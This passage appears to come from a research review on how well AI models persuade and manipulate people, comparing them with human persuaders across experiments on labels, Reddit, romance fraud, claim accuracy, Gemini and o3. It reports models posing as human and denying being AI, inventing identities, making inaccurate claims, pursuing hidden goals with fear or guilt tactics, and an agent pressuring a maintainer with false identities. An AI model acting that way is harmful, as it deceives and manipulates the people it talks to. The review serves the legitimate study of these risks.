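|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

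The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, while the human persuaders' effect could be zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 after about four and a half months and found no evidence that those who had talked to Claude or a canvasser gave more than the control group. Unlike the main experiments, this follow-up was not preregistered.

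A single chat of about 15 minutes still had an effect of two points on a 100-point scale most of a year later. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain this, because it should not last for months. How much the effect matters depends on whether further conversations would add to it, which nobody has tested over such a period. A fraudster, however, needs the effect to last only until the payment has gone through.

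### Where people might still do better

In all of these comparisons, the models argued in writing, which suits a machine that can produce 300 words in a second. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 could also persuade people in spoken conversation, but their study had only 24 participants, who could read a transcript as they listened, and it did not compare GPT-5 with human persuaders. A canvasser can use her face and voice, and an AI's extra words would be less of an advantage if it had to say them aloud.

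Hackenburg and colleagues also prevented everyone from pasting text, so that no human could borrow an AI's words. The human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Someone who sells by text message for a living probably has prepared answers and could write faster than the debaters did. The researchers say experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested. Friends and doctors might too, because people already know and trust them, whereas everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger.

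The people being persuaded were also unusual, because they were online participants who had chosen to take part for about £12 an hour. They could end a conversation after two rounds, but most continued for longer. The AI kept its lead in nearly all of the subgroups the researchers examined, including those based on age and politics. But people who would never join such a study might close the chat window before a model could present its 37 claims. In terms of the earlier formula, the experiments measure success given access and provide little evidence about access.

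A model's effect on people's views also depends on its instructions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to take a side on a political topic had a large effect, while models that discussed the topic without such instructions had no detectable effect. The experiments show what a model can do for someone who wants to persuade, so their results don't apply to every conversation people have with a chatbot about politics.

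Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by giving information, because this had worked best in their earlier research. These instructions may not suit every model. In tests by Chen, Kalla and Le, the same instructions made GPT-4.1 less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, so the AI's lead might have been larger with instructions suited to each model. The instructions also limit what we can learn about manipulation from the experiments, because the models won by supplying arguments and facts, or what looked like facts, and were not asked to frighten, shame or flatter people into agreeing.

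## Whether influence depends on being taken for a human

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and didn't ask them afterwards which they thought it was. Most people took part in several conversations, and the question could have affected the later ones. Some of the AI's lead over the debaters may therefore have come from people who took it for a human.

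Other researchers have studied whether an AI is less persuasive when people know it is an AI. Some asked people whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a person, and others told some people that the AI was a machine and others that it was a person. The second method gives better evidence because it assigns the labels at random. When people guess for themselves, whatever made them suspicious may also have made them easier or harder to persuade.

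### Debaters who guessed

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes 600 short debates in which 900 Americans argued with one another or with GPT-4. Each participant got a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to defend regardless of their own view. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In some debates, the opponent had six facts about them, including their age and political affiliation. The researchers told participants to concentrate on being persuasive rather than on spotting an AI, and asked only at the end whether they thought their opponent was a human or an AI.

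Participants judged GPT-4 to be human in about 25% of their debates with it, and judged real people to be human in 52% of theirs. If we treat this as a two-party Turing test, GPT-4 clearly failed. Its replies were more analytical and harder to read than people's, and participants tended to associate easy-to-read replies with a human opponent.

GPT-4 nevertheless did at least as well as the human debaters. When it had the personal facts, the odds that someone would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people. (The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Without the facts, the odds were 22% higher, which could be due to luck. The paper originally claimed that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author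 Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The correction doesn't overturn GPT-4's lead over the human debaters.

People who thought they had debated an AI also moved further towards their opponent's view than people who thought they had debated a human. Their odds of greater agreement were 37% higher, with a plausible range of 3% to 83%. Perhaps people find it easier to give way when they don't think they are losing to a human. Or perhaps the persuasion came first, and people guessed that a machine had written the arguments because they were so good.

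When the researchers adjusted for whether participants thought their opponent was a human or an AI, GPT-4's advantage fell only from 81% to 70%. This suggests that little of its success depended on that belief. But the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the arguments, because participants formed the belief while reading the arguments.

### The same words under different labels

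Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, avoided this problem by choosing the label themselves. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message, corrected for factual errors, about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. A third group saw no label.

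The messages moved people's support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. The human label added about 1 point compared with the AI label (95% interval from 2.9 points in favour of the human label to 0.8 points in favour of the AI label). Any penalty for being a known AI is therefore unlikely to be more than about a third of the messages' effect. Participants did notice the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it.

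Gallegos and colleagues were mainly interested in laws that would require labels on AI content, so their most important comparison was between the AI label and no label, which differed by only 0.1 points. Comparing the AI label with the human label better shows what a machine gains by passing as human, but that result is a little less clear. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe their label, the human label's advantage grew to 1.8 points and narrowly missed significance. Older participants moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

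The study also used policies that people rarely discuss and don't feel strongly about, so that participants would be open to persuasion. Both labels mentioned expertise, which may have made the AI sound more reliable than a plain "written by AI" label would have. The data are from 2024, and people's opinion of AI may have changed since then.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the effect of labels in conversation and on more firmly held beliefs. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it with facts and evidence over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a neutral or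 more human style.

Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts lowered people's confidence, and that a human expert who could produce the same facts just as calmly would be equally persuasive.

This experiment's weakness is that "expert" only implies a human. In their closing comments, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. People in the expert group also dropped out slightly more often (47.5% compared with 42.7%). The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who had suspected an AI, and when they assumed that no one who dropped out had changed their mind. But if only about half of the expert group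 thought they were talking to a person, a modest advantage for humans would have been hard to detect.

Labels matter more when they bear on whether a claim is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments in which labels on social media posts containing AI-generated images reduced belief by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in what the images implied. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so learning that an AI made it removes the reason to believe it. An argument about college athletes doesn't lose its force this way, because readers can judge it for themselves whoever wrote it.

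### The vaccine sceptics

The strongest evidence that a human label helps comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines, and had them debate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew it was an AI. The researchers told others it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this believable, they added delays, occasional spelling mistakes and a detailed backstory, and ran the experiment only during office hours. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire service. The final sample had 554 people.

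Compared with the control group, people who knew they were talking to an AI lost 7.9 points of confidence in the theory, and people who thought they were talking to a human lost 13.8. The 5.9-point difference (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2) is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to find it easier to back down in front of a machine because it has no politics and won't think less of them. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and felt the AI was more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The higher rating for neutrality accounted statistically for much of the human label's advantage. Participants gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called the AI biased because it had argued against them.

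The main problem is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This removed about a third of the human-label group, since each of the three groups ended up with roughly 185 people. Those who remained may have been unusually trusting and so easier to persuade. The 87 resembled them in age, education and initial belief, but could still have been less trusting.

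We can work out roughly how much the exclusions could matter. Suppose the 87 doubters had lost 7.9 points, like the people who knew they were talking to an AI. The average for the whole human-label group would then have been

(185 × 13.8 + 87 × 7.9) / 272 ≈ 11.9,

which reduces the difference between the labels from 5.9 points to about 4. If the doubters had not changed their minds at all, the difference would have been only about 1.5 points. The human label probably did help, but the effect may be smaller than the headline figure.

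Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because health matters more to people personally, and because people have become more wary of AI. Both explanations are plausible. In research by Ji and Zhang, described in the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), an "AI-written" label also made health messages less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. Unlike Boissin and colleagues, Ballot and colleagues told people outright that their partner was human and kept only those who believed it, so they compared people whose beliefs about their partner differed more sharply.

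### How much passing could add

These experiments make it possible to estimate what a persuader gains by seeming human. Let A be the average effect on people who know that they are talking to an AI, H the average effect on people who think it is human, and q the share of people who think so. The overall effect is

qH + (1 − q)A = A + q(H − A).

The part that depends on passing is q(H − A). With Ballot and colleagues' figures, an AI that nobody takes for a human has an effect of 7.9 points. One that fools half of its audience has an effect of about 10.8 points, and one that fools everybody 13.8. With Gallegos and colleagues' figures, H − A is only about 1 point, so even a perfect imitation would add very little to an effect of nearly 10. (The formula assumes that the people who are taken in are otherwise no easier to persuade than the rest, which may not be true outside an experiment.)

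Even among the vaccine sceptics, the AI kept 57% of its influence when people knew it was an AI. So for arguments about facts and policies, seeming human may help but isn't necessary. But both experiments used messages that persuaded mainly through their content. The value of A could be much lower when people listen because of who they think is speaking.

### Borrowed lives on Reddit

Some statements are persuasive only when they come from a particular kind of person. Unlike a statistic about veterans, which a reader can look up, "I served in Iraq, and I disagree" relies on the speaker having served. An AI can make such a personal statement persuasive only by hiding that it is an AI.

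Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran more than thirty accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted replies by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B without disclosing that an AI wrote them. For each post, the researchers generated sixteen replies, had a language model choose the best, and posted it after a random delay. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed the comments.

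The researchers did not ask the forum's users for consent. For some replies, they used other language models to guess a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and tailored the reply to those guesses. They also told at least some of the models not to prioritise ethical considerations. They informed the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts used in it. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the preprint was taken offline.

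Jaidka and Ahmed examined an archive of 1,532 of the comments. The models were free to invent a life story, and in 43% of the comments they claimed an identity they didn't have, such as a profession, a nationality or a personal experience. But 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources that a reader could look up, such as laws or research. The AI comments relied more on outside sources and less on personal experience than arguments by people on the same forum did.

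Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 67% of the comments either claimed an identity or "targeted" one, but they define targeting broadly. One of their examples is a comment about mental health diagnoses that merely mentions teenagers. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the AI exploited what it knew about a particular user.

The experiment is poor evidence about how persuasive the accounts were. On r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to someone who has changed their mind, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. But users choose whether to award one, and nobody measured their opinions before and after they read a comment. The released archive doesn't say which model wrote a comment or whether the comment was tailored. Most importantly, no account told users that it was an AI, so the experiment has no comparison that could show whether disclosure affects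 influence. Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, so their results don't show whether those with a false identity changed more minds than those without.

### Friendship, romance and fraud

In a romance fraud, the target falls for someone who doesn't exist and later sends that person money or invests on their advice. The fraud depends mainly on the false identity. A reader can still accept an argument about drug imports after learning that an AI wrote it, but someone planning a life with a woman in the beauty industry has no reason left to trust her after learning that she is a program.

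Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied how far AI could take over this kind of fraud. They interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the work of finding targets and winning their trust. These workers followed scripts and playbooks, so new recruits needed little skill. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

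The researchers then compared how well an AI and human operators won people's trust. They told 22 participants that they would text with two people for a week, but one of the two was a language model set up to text like a person. Participants trusted the AI significantly more on established questionnaires about emotional trust (p = 0.007), and they complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operators'.

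This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI can do what a manipulator does, because the participants weren't looking for a machine and the relationship lasted much longer than a Turing test. But the study had only 22 participants. If each of them received one request from each partner, about ten complied with the AI and four with the human. With two separate groups of 22, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Comparing the same people's responses to both partners can be more sensitive than comparing separate groups, and the result for trust is stronger, but the compliance ratio of 46 to 18 is very uncertain.

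The experiment also did not test the final stage of the fraud, in which senior staff persuade the target to hand over large sums. Someone who grants a small request from a friendly stranger may still refuse to give up their savings. The interviews describe ordinary scam work as following a script, so outperforming the people who do it would not show that an AI can match a gifted con artist.

Both partners in this experiment posed as human, so it shows how much influence an AI can have when people believe it is a person, not how much it would lose if they knew the truth. In terms of the formula, Gressel and colleagues measured H, and nobody has measured A. For a fraud that depends on the promise of meeting, A is probably close to zero, so an AI would have to pass for human to have any influence. Gressel and colleagues also found that commercial models from all the major vendors they tested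 readily posed as human and denied being AI, even when the researchers had explicitly prompted them to disclose it.

Some people become attached to companion chatbots they know are machines, and such a chatbot could use that attachment to influence them. Jones and Bergen warn that people who come to rely on simulated company may give whoever controls it power over their opinions and behaviour. They say that AI could become a convincing substitute for friends, colleagues and romantic partners as well as strangers. But a chatbot known to be a machine can't credibly promise to meet someone at the airport or ask for help with a hospital bill.

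### Two abilities in the same models

If seeming human and persuading people are separate abilities, some models should be good at one and bad at the other, and GPT-4o seems to be an example. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments, people took GPT-4o without a persona for the human in only 21% of its games, slightly less often than ELIZA (23%). Yet Hackenburg and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o as one of their six AI persuaders, and in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they knew it was an AI.

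ELIZA seemed human about as often, but it couldn't have argued for anything. It picks out words from what someone types and uses simple rules to turn them into a reply, usually a question. It has no facts about vaccines or college fees and no way to build a case from them. Two systems with almost the same win rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they persuade.

The AI's lead over the elite debaters is an average across several models, so ChatGPT-4o may not have beaten them by the same margin. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o moved British adults by about 10 points, compared with about 8 for the uncoached debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' work. The two experiments used different issues and participants, so the comparison shows only that GPT-4o's effect was similar in size to that of very good human persuaders.

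This is partly because persuading people and passing for human reward different behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues' unconstrained models wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, whereas the 300-character limit in the Turing games allowed only about 50 words. Any interrogator who received such a long, instant reply would know at once which witness was the machine.

When the models' replies were limited in speed and length, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters, but people rated them 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. People also rated the models' arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by nearly 12 points in each case. Long, instant replies full of claims seem to make an AI more persuasive about policy but less like a person. Such replies would presumably ruin a romance fraud, for which Gressel and colleagues had to make their model text like a human.

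The comparison suggests that the two abilities are separate but doesn't prove it. The experiments used different instructions and may have used different versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times. GPT-4o's poor result in the Turing games, 21%, also reflects its prompt, which didn't give it a persona. When it had a persona prompt in an earlier two-party test, interrogators judged it to be human 77% of the time. The same model may well be able to pass for a person and to win an argument, though perhaps not in the same message.

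## Whether persuasion experiments measure manipulation

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people's agreement changed in contests between AI and canvassers or debaters. Whether the winner was also the better manipulator depends on how it changed people's minds.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of a change in belief cannot show whether someone has been deceived. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage, and the seller raises this to 80%. The change is 30 points whether or not the house has a garage, but it leaves her 20 points from the truth if it does and 80 points away if it doesn't. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore measure how far the listener's beliefs end up from the facts. In conversations between AI models, this measure agreed with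 human judgements of deception better than the others they tried.

This measure doesn't work for many of the questions in persuasion experiments. For example, nobody can say how far a person's support for a tax is from the truth, but researchers can check the claims a model makes when arguing for the tax.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a version of which later appeared in *Science*, reports a check of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Its ratings of a sample of claims agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

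The researchers studied what makes a model persuasive, and two of the factors people worry about most had fairly small effects. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average to a typical effect of about 9 points. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's basic training added about 1.6 points.

The model's instructions mattered more. The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, and the best was to tell the model to give facts and evidence. That instruction moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model simply to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from political psychology, such as moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than the simple instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated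 with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The models often got facts wrong, even though these results make them look like rational persuaders. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%.

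Changes to a model's training after the basic stage showed a similar pattern. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that reply. In another, the model learned to imitate conversations that had been persuasive before. The table shows how these and two other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

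| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama models with replies chosen for persuasiveness | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained to copy successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Llama 405B told to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such an AI would move people by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation in the experiments.

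Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, a model can manipulate people unintentionally by persuading them with false claims. Such persuasion is deception only if it is deliberate, and the experiments don't show that the models knew which of their claims were false.

The false claims may also have added little to the persuasive effect. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that those with more false claims were more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of trying to say a lot. But the second test is weak, because the instruction lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.5 points. A model that lied skilfully and often might be more persuasive.

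False claims may persuade as well as true ones, even if they work no better. If persuasion depended only on the number of claims, and each counted equally, 30% of the most persuasive AI's effect, or nearly 5 of its 15.9 points, would come from false statements. This estimate is very rough because the number of claims explains only part of the differences in persuasion, but it suggests that most of the effect comes from claims that are true or mostly accurate.

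Accurate claims can also bypass someone's reasoning if there are too many to think about. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as working only if the evidence holds up when the target scrutinizes it. Someone who gets 300 words in a second may assume the model must have a strong case because it wrote so much. The experiments can't distinguish people who weighed the evidence from people who were swayed by the amount of it.

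### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

To measure manipulation more directly, researchers have to compare a model that uses manipulative tactics with one that uses fewer or none. Akbulut and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the "explicit steering" condition, Gemini had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, it had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Conversations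 in both conditions had at least five exchanges. Instead of talking to an AI, the control group turned over information cards that were also slanted towards one side.

The tasks differed by subject:

- In the policy task, participants discussed a national issue and then had the chance to sign a petition and to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- In the finance task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus in the strategy they had chosen.
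- In the health task, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

Participants made their choices believing that real money was involved. The researchers told them afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

The next table shows how many participants in each condition made the change the researchers were looking for. "Switched" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the middle of the scale. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

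| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, not told to manipulate | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
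| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. In the finance task, for example, 327 people switched after talking to the Gemini that was told to manipulate and 175 did not, for odds of 327/175 = 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, for odds of 153/282 = 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87/0.54, or about 3.4.

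Gemini had its largest effects in finance, where both the version told to manipulate and the version without that instruction clearly did better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to invest. In the policy task, both versions changed more minds and got more signatures than the cards, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, the version without the instruction was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The version told to manipulate did better than the cards only at making people switch, and neither version had a clear effect on what people did.

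The poor results in health have several possible explanations. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and these cards were more persuasive than those in the other tasks. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training makes it cautious on the subject. In finance, some of Gemini's advantage may have come from participants being able to ask how the funds worked.

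A comparison between Gemini and the cards therefore includes any effects of conversation and of Gemini's good arguments, as well as any effect of manipulation. This is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy". The difference between the two versions of Gemini shows the effect of manipulation more clearly.

### Whether the tactics worked

The researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, false promises, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging another group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not.

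The first version of Gemini used these tactics more than three times as often, but the two versions persuaded people about equally well. Among people who started out on the other side, 49% switched with the first version and 46% with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how effective it is.

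The results in the other tasks are more mixed. Telling Gemini to manipulate made a significant difference to three of the six measures of belief, one in finance and both in health, but to none of the six measures of behaviour. So manipulation may help in some settings. However, participants in the health task also rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable and less repetitive, so it may have persuaded them because it was a better conversationalist.

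Individual tactics also gave mixed results. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. For example, Gemini may have tried to frighten people because they were already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it was.

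Any count of manipulative messages is also rough if people can't agree on which messages qualify. Measured against ordinary people's judgements, the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts agreed with the judge slightly more than they did with ordinary people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the figures were 0.15 and −0.05. Still, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for such errors to explain.

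A persuader could plausibly use more manipulation without getting better results. A householder who already has good reasons to buy an alarm may not need to be frightened into it, and one who notices the salesman trying to frighten him may send him away. Manipulation can also fail completely. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

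Results also varied by country, mostly between India and the other two. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate and spend in the policy and health tasks, but less likely to strengthen their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that a result from one country may not apply in another. But their comparisons between countries pool all the conditions, including the cards, so Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and donate with or without Gemini. To show that Gemini was better at manipulating people in one country than another, the researchers would have to compare the gap between Gemini's results and the cards' results in each country.

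### The missing human manipulator

No human tried to manipulate anyone in these experiments, so they can't show whether Gemini manipulates people as well as a human can. In the finance task, the version told to manipulate persuaded 65% of the people who had started out preferring the other fund. A human salesman with the same hidden goal and list of tactics might have persuaded 50% of them, or 80%, and the study provides no evidence favoring either figure.

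The contests with debaters can't fill this gap, because a model's advantage in argument might not carry over to manipulation. The AI won by making a large number of claims and lost its lead when it had to write as briefly as a person, but frightening or shaming someone may depend less on how much one writes. The romance-scam study compared an AI with human operators whose job was to win people's trust, but it had only 22 participants. A good test would use Akbulut and colleagues' tasks, with people who have some skill at manipulation in Gemini's place. Only some of them would be told to manipulate.

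The choices in the DeepMind experiments weren't clearly bad for the participants either. A risky fund suits some investors, and both supplements had advantages. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested situations that included worse choices, such as hiring the weaker of two candidates. Participants who had no second AI to warn them chose the option that served a model's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. This experiment had no human manipulator for comparison either.

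### Persuading without knowing what the target wants

People usually think a skilled manipulator needs a good idea of what the target believes and wants, as in the earlier example of the accounts clerk. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to understand people's behaviour through their beliefs and desires. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, could use theory of mind to persuade people. Cameron Jones, who ran the San Diego Turing tests, co-wrote the paper.

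They designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target starts out preferring C, and would choose B if it knew everything. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts without learning certain others. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and cares about, then reveal the right facts and keep quiet about the rest.

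Guessing doesn't work well. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two would spoil the plan, and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals a fact at random n times, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding both facts that would spoil the plan. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts then come up. The result is highest, at about 7.5%, when n is 6. Revealing more facts makes success less likely because they will probably include a harmful one.

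Moore and colleagues ran three versions of the game. In the first, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything, and responded only to facts. In the second, the targets were people who had to act on values the researchers assigned them and earned a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people acted on their own values, which they had given in a survey beforehand. In half the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the others had to find out.

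| Target | Persuader | Success when the persuader had to find out | Success when the persuader was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

When o3 had to work out what information and preferences the target program had been given, it did no better than guessing. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts. When o3 could see the program's information and preferences, it chose the right facts far more often than people did. It seems to have been weak at getting information from the target, though Moore and colleagues say that limits on planning or memory could also explain the result.

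This weakness hardly mattered with human targets. In the third version, when o3 had to find out for itself what the target knew or wanted, it asked only 0.6 questions about this per game but still succeeded 43% of the time. People were more helpful than the program and often volunteered what they cared about. They could also be persuaded by more than facts. Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations if its values had matched people's survey answers. It would have agreed with o3 in 12% of the games in the third version, while people agreed in 66%.

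The evidence that o3 could persuade people without finding out much about them is stronger than the evidence that it did so better than humans. In both versions with human targets, its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and wanted. Without that information, its lead could be due to chance. The 94% figure comes from 18 games. The researchers also excluded more than half of the completed games in the third version, because the target's first choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey.

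Some of what o3 did may have been manipulation. In one conversation, it tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. That could be a fair argument or a trick, depending on whether the claim is true and whether o3 had any grounds for it. Moore and colleagues think persuaders may have succeeded partly by exploiting errors in reasoning, but they did not count manipulative tactics.

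At least in the second version, people weren't talked into bad choices. They almost never chose a proposal worse for them than the one the program would have picked, and in 19% of games they chose a better one. The human persuaders also did far better with people than they would have with the program, so o3 was not the only persuader to manage without a careful plan.

Unlike Google DeepMind's experiment, this one compares AI with human persuaders, and it suggests where human manipulators might still have an advantage. Moore and colleagues expect people to do better than models like o3 against targets who think carefully about what they hear, because persuading such targets requires fitting the argument to them. An experienced clerk who volunteers no information and checks every claim is more like the program than like the average participant. However, o3 is from 2025, and newer models may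 be better at asking questions.

### How developers and the law test for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all mention manipulation or a related concept in documents they publish about their models. Google DeepMind used its own experiments in the safety reports for Gemini 3 Pro.

Many existing tests don't involve people. Some check a model's replies for manipulative patterns, such as flattery or attempts to keep the user talking. Others have the model talk to a simulated person, and others check whether it refuses to help with unethical persuasion. Such tests cost little to run and can show what a model tends to do. But as Akbulut and colleagues argue, an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind, and a simulated person may not react as a real one would. In their simulated conversations, the version of Gemini told to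 manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies, about twice as often as with real participants.

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on the outcome. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 forbids AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the Act also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Frightening a householder into buying a useful alarm might not count as manipulation by this standard, although it does by Google DeepMind's definition.

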